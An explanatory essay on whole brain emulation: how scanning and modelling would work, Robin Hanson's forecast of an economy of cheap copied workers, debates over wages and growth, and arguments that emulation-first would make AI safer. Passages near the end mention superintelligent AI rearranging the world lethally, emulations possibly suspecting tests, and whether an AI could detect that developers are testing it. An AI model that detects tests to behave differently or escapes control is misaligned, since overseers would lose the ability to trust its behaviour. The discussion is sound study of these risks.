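# Brain emulation scenarios: what they imply for AI risk, AI timelines and altruistic priorities

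## What brain emulation is and what the scenario assumes

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. It is also called "mind uploading" or, in most technical writing, "whole brain emulation". Neuroscientists would like an emulation to experiment on, and some people hope to outlive their bodies as one. Most of the argument about emulation, though, concerns labour. An emulated worker can be copied, and if copies became cheap early enough, they might do most of the world's work.

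"Early enough" means before artificial intelligence (AI) could do that work. AI here means only systems that people design or train without copying anybody's brain, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. "Emulation first" means that human emulations arrive before AGI, and "AI first" means that AGI arrives before human emulations. Predictions about emulation depend heavily on which order the forecaster had in mind.

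### Scanning, modelling, running

The standard account of how to make an emulation is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report, or "roadmap", from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The first step is a scan, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), says that complete wiring maps, or connectomes, so far exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly.

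The next step is to turn the pictures into a model. Image-processing software traces every neuron through the stack, finds its synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates quantities such as how strongly one cell drives another. This produces a database with an entry for each part. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong (a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk). Pictures of dead tissue are not enough to determine many of the quantities the model needs, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want recordings from living brains.

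Then a computer runs the model, working out each part's next state from its current state and its inputs. To supply the inputs, the emulation needs a robotic or simulated body and something for that body to sense. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expected a mind without any such connection to go mad or attempt suicide. He thought quite crude eyes and fingers would be enough for a novelist or a mathematician.

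It also needs update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to days. Learning and memory depend on these changes. A model without update rules can react to things but cannot form a memory, and according to the 2026 memo it would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Such a model would interest neuroscientists but would be almost useless for doing a job.

### Copying a program nobody understands

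Hanson compared emulation to porting software to explain how it might come before AGI. Porting moves an old program to a new kind of computer by translating it piece by piece, which requires knowing the language it is written in but not why it works. The alternative is to work out what the program does and write a new one that does the same, which is like designing an intelligence from scratch. To emulate a brain, its makers need a good model of small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and of how each unit responds to its neighbours, but they don't need a theory of how the whole brain thinks.

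Sandberg and Bostrom accept this but add that some understanding of function is necessary in practice, because researchers have to decide which measurements matter and recognise a working brain.

A more hostile response appears in the LessWrong comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. The commenter argues that emulating without understanding is hopeless, because even the fastest computer available cannot run the 1972 game Pong in real time if it simulates the chip transistor by transistor. The commenter may well be right about transistors, but ordinary emulators work one level up, with logical operations on bits instead of electric currents, and nobody has to understand the game to do that. The objection is serious if the brain has no comparable level, or if finding it requires the understanding that porting should make unnecessary.

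### How much detail is enough

So the level of detail is an important open choice. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from large functional modules at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. Lower levels require less understanding but more computing power, because the physics of molecules is simpler than the function of a brain region, but there are vastly more molecules to track.

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, the attendees, a mix of enthusiasts and specialists, generally thought that brain emulation would require a model at levels 4 to 6. A level 4 model is a network of neurons that fire in discrete spikes, and it includes the changing states of their synapses. Level 5 adds the voltages, ion channels and ion concentrations of the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two attendees thought that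 a coarser model might be enough. Two others suspected that early emulations would need level 8 or 9, where the model follows the states and positions of protein complexes.

The poll rests on an assumption that the roadmap calls scale separation. A physicist can predict the light of a laser from a few large-scale quantities without tracking individual atoms, but nobody can do the same for a turbulent fluid, where small disturbances keep growing into large ones. Emulation is feasible only if the brain resembles the laser in this respect at some usable level, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that proof to the contrary would make emulation infeasible. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which details are necessary as an unresolved question, and MIT's McGovern Institute quotes a researcher who sees no scientific consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would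 be.

### Simulating tissue and emulating a person

The roadmap also separates emulation from simulation, and the distinction can be made exact. Let $x(t)$ be the state of a brain at time $t$, $I$ its inputs and $O$ its outputs:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model has its own state $X$ and functions $F$ and $G$. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F$ is the same as $f$ up to a one-to-one relabelling of states, which means that the model's internal states change in the same way as the brain's.

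No model of a brain could pass even the first test for long if the test were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation of a woman that met this standard would do something she might have done, but not necessarily what she would have done.

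Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on five years of newly collected data. The same distinction applies there, because matching brain data does not by itself reproduce the brain's mechanism, let alone one person's memories.

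A realistic model of brain tissue is not necessarily an emulation of a person. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, aimed to simulate a rodent brain, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a web companion to the survey, reports that several of the project's original goals proved harder than expected. Even complete success would have produced a simulation of rodent brain tissue that did not reproduce any particular animal. The roadmap's success criteria range from a brain that is human in a generic way, through one with most of a particular person's memories and skills, to an emulation that can fill a social role, for instance by doing every task in some human job. The economic scenario requires emulations that meet the last of these criteria. It does not require them to be conscious, which the roadmap treats as a separate criterion.

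### Copying, saving, changing speed, deleting

If someone meets that standard, the emulation is a large file and a machine that runs it. Whoever controls both can copy the emulation, save it, run it faster or slower, and delete it. Nearly all the later arguments depend on these four abilities.

The scenario depends most on the ability to copy emulations. Reading out the state of one emulation and writing it into blank hardware creates a second, identical mind, and the two start to diverge at once. A human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but a copy of an emulated lawyer can start on the next case immediately. All the emulations copied from one original human form a copy clan, which could in principle have millions of members.

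Saved copies protect against accidents. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time (time as they experience it). A saved copy also lets someone run the same mind repeatedly from the same starting point, which is equally useful for testing whether it is trustworthy and for finding out what breaks it. Hanson warned in 1994 that a thief who stole one copy could duplicate it a million times and force the duplicates to work.

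An emulation at 1,000 times human speed lives a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. In Hanson's 2016 book, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If that is right, one worker at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as a thousand at human speed, so an employer can choose between many workers and one very fast expert.

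Because emulations can be deleted, an emulation can make a short-lived copy of itself for one task, and the copy ends or retires when the task is done. Hanson calls these copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work, many of them on jobs of about an hour. He compares ending a spur to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because the person continues but loses the memory of one evening. Many readers will think that the copy dies. How far emulated workers would share Hanson's view matters a good deal, because the arrangement requires either their consent or someone with the power to impose it on them.

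### What the scenario takes for granted

The scenario adds three assumptions to the technology itself.

Hanson assumes that copies of an emulation are cheap, then applies standard economics and other established science to see what follows. If a copy cost more to run than its work could earn, emulations would stay rare, and there would not be enough of them to push wages down as he describes.

Hanson's scenario assumes that engineers can make a limited set of tweaks to the mind but do not yet understand the brain as a whole well enough to reorganise it. Without this assumption, we could no longer use what we know about human beings to predict how the workers behave.

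The scenario assumes that AI cannot yet do the work emulations would do. Hanson's book assumes AI is less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. If AI could do the work more cheaply, employers would have no reason to hire emulations.

Hanson does not expect these conditions to last. In his 1994 essay, the era of emulation ends once AI reaches human level at a competitive price, or once people learn to modify minds substantially. In his book, the era lasts perhaps a year or two of calendar time, or a millennium or two as experienced by emulations running at 1,000 times human speed.

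The last two assumptions also require an odd state of knowledge, in which scientists understand the brain's parts well enough to copy them but understand its organisation too poorly to improve on it or borrow from it for AI. Porting shows that this state is possible, but it is much less clear whether it would last long.

### From 1994 to the present dispute

Hanson's 1994 essay took the engineering as given and focused on the economics. The roadmap focused on the engineering, and its workshop, which Hanson attended, deliberately left out social and ethical questions. According to LessWrong's *Whole brain emulation*, the roadmap concluded that human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technological trends continued and there was enough funding. At that time, Sandberg and Bostrom could present emulation as a more measurable goal than AI, since nobody had a clear way to measure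 how far off AI was.

In the reading list of the EA Forum's *Whole brain emulation* entry, the subject widens after that, with a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman on making trustworthy emulations out of untrustworthy ones and a 2014 paper by Sandberg on ethics. Hanson's book followed in 2016. Interest in a crash programme later led to *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that included Sandberg.

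In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the new survey, recalls that he came to emulation mainly to limit the dangers of AI. By 2025, rapid progress in AI had made him less sure that emulation would help. He still expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades.

The dispute now has four main positions. Hanson argues that emulations would create a huge, fast-growing economy of poor workers, most of whom would still find life worth living, and that trying to delay emulation would be a mistake. A second camp sees emulation as a safer route to advanced AI, because an emulated person would start out with human values. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a 2022 EA Forum post, takes this view, though the discussion there gave emulation only a small chance of arriving first.

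*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees that a finished human emulation would be very helpful. It objects that the research would first produce partial emulations (models of only some part or function of the brain), and that AI developers could use what they learn from these to build dangerous AI sooner. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes the fourth position, that emulation will arrive too late and cost too much to matter much either way.

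These views are divided most by the question of whether AI or brain emulation comes first. If AI does, it removes the labour market from Hanson's scenario and leaves little time for emulations to help with AI safety. The views also differ on what emulations would value after a great deal of copying, selection and possibly tampering. People who hope emulations will improve safety need them to stay recognisably decent, while Hanson expects competition to favour the copies most willing to work for little pay. Even people who accepted all of Hanson's forecasts could disagree about whether to welcome the result, since that depends on whether the emulated workers would have good lives.

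## Hanson's case for an economy of copied workers

Hanson's central prediction is that cheap emulations would push wages down to little more than the cost of running an emulated worker. He made the argument in his 1994 essay and kept its logic in his 2016 book, which added numbers and much more detail about how the workers would live. The argument is ordinary supply and demand, except that the supply of skilled workers can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

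### Why wages would fall

Hanson starts with an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having more of herself around. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy would have to build a life without them. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living.

He gives the condition in words, but it is easy to write down. Let $w$ be the copy's annual wage, $h$ the cost of running her hardware, $r$ the repayments on the loan that paid for it, and $m$ the least she is willing to live on. She accepts the copy if

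$$w \ge h + r + m$$

While the wage is above this sum, the lender makes money too, so neither of them has much reason to stop at one copy. Each new lawyer competes for the same legal work, which lowers the wage a little. Copying stops being profitable once $w$ falls to $h + r + m$.

Hanson recognizes that the lawyer has a reason to limit her copies, since each one also lowers her own wage. But her restraint protects her only if every other emulated lawyer shows the same restraint, and anyone with a lower $m$ has a reason not to. So the wage ends up near the lowest figure that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. Many existing lawyers lose their work even though the number of lawyers has gone up, and a large fraction of the new total are copies of one woman. Even if most emulations find the idea repugnant, Hanson's argument needs only a few who don't, provided there are too many of them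 to conspire to keep their pay high.

Bill Woolsey, commenting on the economics site Econlib (2016), objected that this argument borrows from Malthus without his mechanism. In Malthus's theory, sexual desire keeps producing children until wages fall to subsistence. Emulations don't reproduce as a side effect of anything they enjoy, so why would there be so many of them? Nobody has to want a large population for one to arise. Employers want jobs done and lenders want a return, so copying continues until every job that pays more than a copy costs is filled.

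The same reasoning applies to trades in which no emulation has experience. If the wage there exceeds the minimum by enough to pay for training, a lender can fund a copy to learn the trade. Hanson expected some friction early on. Emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors', new workers of any kind need time to learn from their colleagues, and a trade that depends on originality might suffer if it hired a million versions of one mind.

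In *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Klein (2016) asked whether humans and machines might work side by side. Hanson answered that this is plausible for machines very unlike us, because each would be better at many jobs. But he argued that emulations are so similar to us that if they are much better at any jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them, which would leave people little to specialise in.

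### How low, and how few people

In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware and utilities, once about 1,000 people have become emulations that compete for jobs and engineers have about 1,000 useful tweaks to apply to their minds.

A factor of four is a wide range. If the hardware costs \$1,000 a year, wages of \$1,100 and \$4,000 both fit the prediction, but a worker earning \$4,000 would have three quarters of her pay left for other things. In his 2016 review of the book, Peter McCluskey asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, reads Hanson as hinting at 50%, and worries that short summaries will lose the difference. He also doubts that "poor" is the right word. One could equally describe the same workers as rich by our standards but with very high living expenses, and he sees no objective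 unit of value that would settle the question.

Differences in pay between workers would mostly disappear. Employers today pay extra for talent because it is scarce, but they could copy the most talented emulation as easily as any other. Hanson expects wages to vary mainly with the cost of training, in a passage that his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes on Econlib. Employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, because lawyers would no longer cost much more.

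Its workers would also be copies of very few people. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive copy clans to earn most of the wages. His estimates have varied. In 1994 he thought copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs, and he told Klein that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans. On any of these estimates, a typical reader has a negligible chance of founding a large clan.

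With so few sellers, price-fixing might be possible. Hanson says his wage prediction assumes that enough emulations are willing to be copied and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. The second assumption looks shakier. In 1994 he suggested that a clan might centralise its decisions about copying, much as a software company does, so that it could charge more than a copy costs and recover what it spent on training. Entry from other trades limits this. If emulated surgeons held their fees well above the floor, any other able clan could borrow money to train a single surgeon and then copy it.

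### A worked example

How many copies would it take? The following example is only an illustration, and its round numbers are not Hanson's. Suppose output $Y$ depends on labour $L$ and on capital $K$ (machines, buildings and everything else productive except workers) like this:

$$Y = K^{0.4} L^{0.6}$$

In a competitive market an employer pays a worker what one more worker would add to output, which is

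$$w = 0.6\,(K/L)^{0.4}$$

With capital fixed, the wage falls to a twentieth of its original level when $L^{0.4}$ rises twentyfold, which means $L$ rises by a factor of $20^{2.5}$, or about 1,800. Output then rises by a factor of $20^{1.5}$, or about 89. Owners of capital still receive 40% of output, so their income also rises about 89-fold. Total wages rise by the same factor but are split among about 1,800 times as many workers.

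The formula cannot reproduce Hanson's prediction that wages will make up a rising share of world income, because it gives labour 60% of output however many workers there are. For the share to rise, labour would have to replace capital more readily than the formula allows (an elasticity of substitution above one). Hanson does expect some replacement, since emulations on very low wages would use fewer computers and other productivity aids than we do.

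Capital would grow too. The copies would need hardware and would pay its rent from their wages, and the owners of everything else would have 89 times their old income to invest. More capital would raise wages, which would make copying profitable again. So in Hanson's scenario, growth produces more workers but leaves their pay roughly unchanged.

### Why the economy might double in weeks

Economists often assume that doubling every input to production doubles output. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* gives the reason, which is that one could set up identical copies of the existing production processes. At present nobody can do this quickly, because the staff for the second set of factories would take twenty years to grow up. In the formula above, doubling the capital without doubling the workers raises output by only 32%. Hanson's main reason for expecting faster growth is that factories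 could make labour as fast as they make other capital. (He doesn't think the high speed of emulated minds would add much.)

One way to estimate the doubling time is therefore to ask how fast factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson cites 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in about three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if the other half took ten times longer, in five weeks. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, quotes a related estimate that machine shops and factories today need one to three months to make machines with a total mass comparable to that of the machines they contain. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing could replicate itself in a few weeks to a few months.

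His other method extrapolates from past changes in economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, which is far faster than the farming economy grew, and the farming economy grew far faster than the foraging one. Hanson estimates that if growth speeds up by a similar factor in the next era, the economy will double every week to every month. He calls this a weak clue but one of the few available, and he uses one month for the rest of the book.

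If the economy now doubles every fifteen years, a doubling time of one month would mean growth 180 times as fast, and one week would mean nearly 800 times as fast. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that growth rates have twice before jumped by more than a factor of fifty. A fifty-fold jump from today's rate would give a doubling time of just over three and a half months. Hanson's later statement of the trend, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, is looser, with the economy doubling "every few months or faster".

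Caplan called the growth forecast the book's "single craziest claim" in his review for Econlib (2016). He thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, from zoning laws to natural resources, and that humans would have to do any crucial task that emulations did badly, at the usual human pace. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, that one could have made the same argument against the jump from foraging to farming, or from farming to industry. Obstacles may well have delayed those transitions, but people eventually overcame them, and a city or nation has a strong motive to remove such obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world. In his Econlib rejoinder, Caplan wrote that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and that its probability is at most one in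 a million even if emulations arrive. He also predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

Hanson and Caplan both seem overconfident. Two earlier jumps are a tiny sample. The factory figures are better evidence, but they give the doubling time of the whole economy only if everything a factory depends on (mines, power stations, ports, building permits) can double at the same pace, and if the factories make little besides more of themselves. So they are closer to a lower limit on the doubling time than to a central estimate. But one in a million is an extraordinarily low probability for a prediction when, according to Hanson, standard growth models support it and Caplan concedes that they do. Intermediate positions are also possible. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), expect an AI-driven economy that doubles every year or two, which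 is much slower than Hanson predicts but many times faster than today's economy.

The wage argument doesn't depend on who is right about this, because wages fall if copies multiply faster than capital, and slow growth in capital makes that easier. Several of Hanson's other predictions do depend on it, including how fast emulations would run and how quickly human savings would grow.

### Clans, short-lived copies and speed

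Cheap copying would change how employers train people and whom they trust. A clan could train one member for a job and then copy her, spreading the cost of training over all the copies. Hanson notes that employers would then want trainees to vary widely in ability, because only the best one is copied, but would want workers to vary little.

Clans would also make lending easier. If one copy deliberately defaulted, a bank could refuse to deal with any member of its clan. A bank could also lend to the clan as a whole. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families, and he expects the clan to be the usual unit of finance, legal liability, politics and wage bargaining. Employers would know each big clan well from long experience with its members and would discriminate against less familiar clans. Hanson also expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family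 nepotism is for us.

Short-lived copies save money because nobody pays for hardware to run them on nights and weekends. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, and the arithmetic seems about right. An emulation who works twelve hours of each subjective day needs two hours of hardware for every hour of work, one who works eight hours needs three, and a copy that exists only while working needs one. Hanson gets the typical length of a task, about an hour, from research on fatigue. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by about 1% a minute during rest, so people do best with fairly frequent breaks.

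Alexander's Slate Star Codex review gives the example of an emulated surgeon. The hospital saves her after one good night's sleep and starts a copy whenever an operating theatre opens. When the copy tires, she finishes her current operation and ends, and the hospital starts the rested version again, so the surgeon never needs to sleep a second time. This works because one day's operations don't require any memory of the day before. When a reader on Econlib asked why anybody would leave an emulation running after a task, Hanson answered that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. That knowledge is lost when a short-lived copy ends, so some emulations have to keep running to accumulate it.

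Short-lived copies would also allow transactions that are impossible now. Suppose one emulation wants to convince another of something but can't reveal her reasons. Each puts a copy of herself into a sealed system that can output only a single yes or no. The copies discuss the secret freely and then end, and the second emulation learns only whether she would have agreed.

Hanson expects emulations to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. He argues on Overcoming Bias that training goes out of date as the economy changes, so emulations should run fast enough to fit a career into a single economic doubling. At 1,000 times human speed, one month lasts 83 subjective years. The figure depends on the growth estimate, and if the economy doubled every two years instead, a speed of about 50 times human speed would be enough. Managers and programmers would run faster than average, since a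 fast manager can coordinate more people. Distance would also matter more to fast emulations. Those at the typical speed would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, and a one-hour flight would take them about forty subjective days, which is part of why Hanson expects them to live in a few dense cities.

### Retirement, and people with and without capital

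Minds become less flexible with experience, and Hanson expects an emulation to lose out to younger competitors after a subjective century or a few. She can then retire cheaply by slowing down. In Alexander's example, she has saved \$10, and running at human speed costs \$100 a year. At a thousandth of human speed she needs only ten cents a year, which a 1% return on her savings would cover indefinitely. But a subjective week then takes her about twenty calendar years. Wars and upheavals that are generations apart for working emulations would come minutes apart for her, and her life expectancy depends on civilisation surviving them.

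Biological humans would be in much the same position, as slow people living on their investments in a fast world. Hanson expects them to own a shrinking fraction of world wealth while the total value of what they own rises quickly. This describes humans collectively, and an individual could do much worse. In the worked example, wages fall to a twentieth, so the labour of a woman with a \$60,000 salary becomes worth \$3,000 a year. An emulation can live on the new wage because hardware costs set the floor, but a human who has to buy food and housing probably can't.

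If the woman also had investments that paid her \$650 a year, and their income rose 89-fold along with everybody else's, she would come out slightly ahead. At a 5% return, she would need about \$13,000 of shares. It matters which assets she owns, because a high average return on capital doesn't help someone whose only asset is a house in the wrong place. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify and save, and if possible to exchange part of their future wages for other assets. In 2016 he added insurance. People with no savings can't follow any of this advice unless someone else pays for it.

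Hanson suggests taxing emulations and copies and giving the proceeds to those who would lose out, which he thinks is much better than a ban. In the example, replacing every human wage would take less than 1% of the new output. He is not confident that governments would manage it, because they would have to identify the losers and have often failed to strike bargains of this kind. He also notes that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

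All of this assumes that emulations respect human property. Hanson argues that retirees today are also unproductive and outnumbered, yet we rarely rob them, partly because doing so would threaten the laws that protect everybody else. Retired emulations would have the same interest in those laws. He thinks humans would be safer if they were integrated with emulations, since violent revolts are more common when one group lives apart from the rest.

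Caplan replied that if each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the annual chance is around 40%, because so many generations pass in a calendar year. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. At Hanson's typical emulation speed, a year holds only forty generations of 25 subjective years each, which lowers the annual risk to 18%, still far too high for a retirement plan. The risk per generation may also fall over time, since property laws that have lasted through ten generations are probably sturdier than new ones. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what happens to humans after the first year or two.

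### Could anyone limit the copying?

Hanson first asks what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, because he thinks we can't usefully decide how to change the future without knowing where it is already heading. That is a sensible way to start, but it means his book describes a world with competitive markets and little regulation, and the real one may differ. In a discussion of emulations for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does, and therefore has reservations about Hanson's predictions of what emulations would value. If Oesterheld is right, Hanson's wage prediction is at least as doubtful, since it depends directly on unrestricted copying.

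Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could keep wages up, but he thinks it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. In the 1994 essay he warned that if one country banned emulation, another would develop it, and that even under a world government people might copy themselves and hide it with cryptography.

Secret copying seems the lesser problem, since a limit on copying can still work despite considerable evasion. In the example economy, hidden copies equal to a tenth of the legal workforce would lower wages by only about 4%. A hidden workforce large enough to halve wages would need so much computing hardware, power and cooling that it would be difficult to conceal.

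Competition from other countries is a much bigger difficulty for regulation. A country whose economy doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, and any country that had held out would have to join in or become irrelevant. Hanson's pessimism about regulation therefore depends on his growth estimate. If the permissive country's economy doubled every two years instead, the others would still feel pressure to join in, but they would have years to negotiate.

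### Who would own the gains

Hanson assumes that much of the new wealth reaches ordinary people through the shares they already own. In his 1994 version, they own part of the firms that lend to emulations, and a large part of the emulations' wages repays those loans. But ownership is unequal now, and there are reasons to think emulation would concentrate it further.

The biggest rewards might go to whoever controls something nobody else can supply. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em* imagined researchers who modify a worker to do the same job with 10% less computing power and license the change for 5% of her wages. Every employer in the industry would switch, and the researchers would collect 5% of its wage bill until somebody improved on their version. The first people to become emulations would have a similar advantage, because they would have more experience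 and a proven record by the time others arrived.

Hanson uses that advantage to argue against delay. If politicians hold emulation back, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first few emulations can run faster and copy themselves more cheaply when they arrive, and latecomers have less chance of catching up. He concludes that delay would increase inequality and make the transition more sudden. The argument is reasonable for inequality among emulations. It applies much less to humans, who might use the extra years to acquire the diversified assets he tells them to buy.

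In a critique that Hanson discusses on Overcoming Bias, Steve Fuller fears a world in which companies like Google and Amazon generate most of society's wealth from data that people give them for free. A brain scan would be the extreme case of such data. Fuller also complains that Hanson erases the distinction between labour and technology, which Hanson accepts as a fair description. The distinction matters for ownership because an emulation is both a worker and a machine, and we ordinarily assume that workers own their labour while companies own their machines.

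If companies owned emulations outright, they would pay almost no wages and keep the gains. Caplan expects this. He argues that most people, and therefore the law, would not regard emulations as human, so the people making copies could hold them as slaves. Hanson replies that the first scans destroy the brain, so the first people scanned either expect good treatment as emulations or are killed against their will. He adds that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery. He is right about the profit, since an owner who must pay for the hardware anyway saves little by withholding a wage barely above the hardware's cost, but whether the workers are free still matters a great deal to them.

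### How far to trust so detailed a forecast

The book covers far more than wages. Hanson predicts the layout of cooling pipes and the religious habits of emulations, and spends two pages on how they will swear. Alexander, who admired the book, thought this level of detail strange for a forecast about a century away. Hanson had defended long-range forecasting with examples, but most looked only ten to thirty years ahead and predicted simple quantities such as population. The one comparable case was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, whom Hanson credits with foreseeing many basic features of life in 2000. Alexander judged only eight of the article's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw the instant transmission of pictures, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q.

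Watkins's most instructive error was predicting that some letters would disappear from the alphabet. On Alexander's reading, he dropped them because they were inefficient, and Hanson often reasons the same way when he assumes that competition will lead emulations to adopt the best available institutions, including prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades. But inefficient habits can last a very long time if changing them requires everybody to change at once. This is much less of a problem for Hanson's wage argument, because a few people acting on their own would be enough to start wages falling.

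Hanson does not claim much certainty. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming them. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. In his reply to Alexander's review, Hanson wrote that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's claims about what would happen if cheap emulations came next, and disagrees only about how likely that is and how good it would be. This overstates their agreement, because Alexander also expects employers to drug and modify emulations until they hardly resemble people, which is a disagreement about what would happen.

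Caplan disagrees on similar grounds, since he thinks employers would copy only the most docile people they could find. When Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of the book, Caplan reported that they were 80% wrong. Working from Caplan's list of errors, Hanson counted 63%, and traced half of those to Caplan's assumption that emulations would be like robots. Most of the book's thousands of details rely on emulations behaving much as people do now, so they will tend to fail together if employers can select or manufacture workers who don't. The prediction of low wages would survive, because such workers would presumably accept low pay even more readily.

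## The case that emulation before AI would be safer

Employers in Hanson's economy would copy and speed up their workers for profit. Some people who worry about AI would like to use the same abilities to make AI safer. They expect that somebody will eventually build AI far more capable than any human, and fear that its designers will not know how to give it goals we could live with. If emulations came first, copies of careful people could work on that problem at great speed.

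In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that a very intelligent system would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that most rearrangements on that scale would kill us. Since the range of possible goals is vast, it would be very hard to design a powerful AI that left us alone. An emulation initially avoids this problem because it starts with the goals of a particular person.

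Salamon does not think the world could stop at emulation. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so AGI follows unless research halts permanently. She tentatively concludes that humanity's chances are better if emulation comes before AGI.

### Why trust a copied person?

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, adapts several considerations from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People have a lot of experience understanding human minds, so they might find it easier to predict what an emulation would do and prevent unintended behaviour. An emulation would also probably keep motives similar to the original brain's, whereas it is unclear what goals many kinds of advanced AI have, or whether they have any.

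In a blog post, O'Callahan (2013) treats copying an adult's brain as safer than writing an intelligence from scratch. He puts emulating an infant's brain and raising the emulated child somewhere in between. The child would grow up in surroundings nobody would choose for a child, and it is hard to predict what kind of person would result. On this view, much of the reassurance in copying an adult comes from knowing how that person has turned out, and not only from the brain being human.

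But people can be selfish and cruel, as 80,000 Hours points out, and their motives might not survive a move to a very strange digital environment. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that a single emulation could become a vast population of very fast thinkers that humanity probably couldn't keep up with. Hardly anybody has a track record with power like that, and a good record in ordinary life is weak evidence of how someone would use it.

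Testing could supply some of the missing evidence. Salamon suggests repeatedly starting a person from the same saved state, observing her carefully, and then assigning her copies to narrow roles in a larger system. For example, testers could give a copy the chance to steal a dangerous file with no apparent risk of getting caught. If she refused in a thousand varied trials, they would know more about her honesty than any employer now knows about an employee's.

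The trials would still have gaps. An emulation knows that she is an emulation, so she may suspect a test. The result also applies to her as she was when she was saved, and she may be quite different after decades of subjective work. Her employers could keep restarting the tested version, but each restart would erase everything she had learned since that version was saved. Salamon herself compares the arrangement to a panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and accepts that moral objections might prevent it.

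### Copied experts as safety researchers

Jeff Kaufman's *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) explains why saved copies could be more useful for research than extra staff. A laboratory could save a copy of a researcher at her intellectual best and give that version an hour with each new problem. It could also run many copies at once, each on a different approach.

Copies could also help researchers deal with uncertainty. Suppose a researcher doesn't know whether an AI could detect that its developers are testing it. She can try to reason through both cases, but her doubt gets in the way. Kaufman suggests strongly assuring one copy of her that the AI can detect tests and another that it can't, then having each work out the consequences. This would require lying to at least one of them. Kaufman also proposes experiments that use copies of the same person as the treatment and control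 groups, which would remove much of the noise from research on education and productivity.

A thousand copies of one researcher would still not be as good as a thousand different researchers. If one copy overlooks a flaw in a safety proposal because of how she habitually thinks, the others probably will too. A sensible project would copy several people who disagree with one another, so it would have to find several people it can trust.

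### Why sooner might mean more gradual

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and the technology's impact would therefore be more gradual. This argument has little to do with human values.

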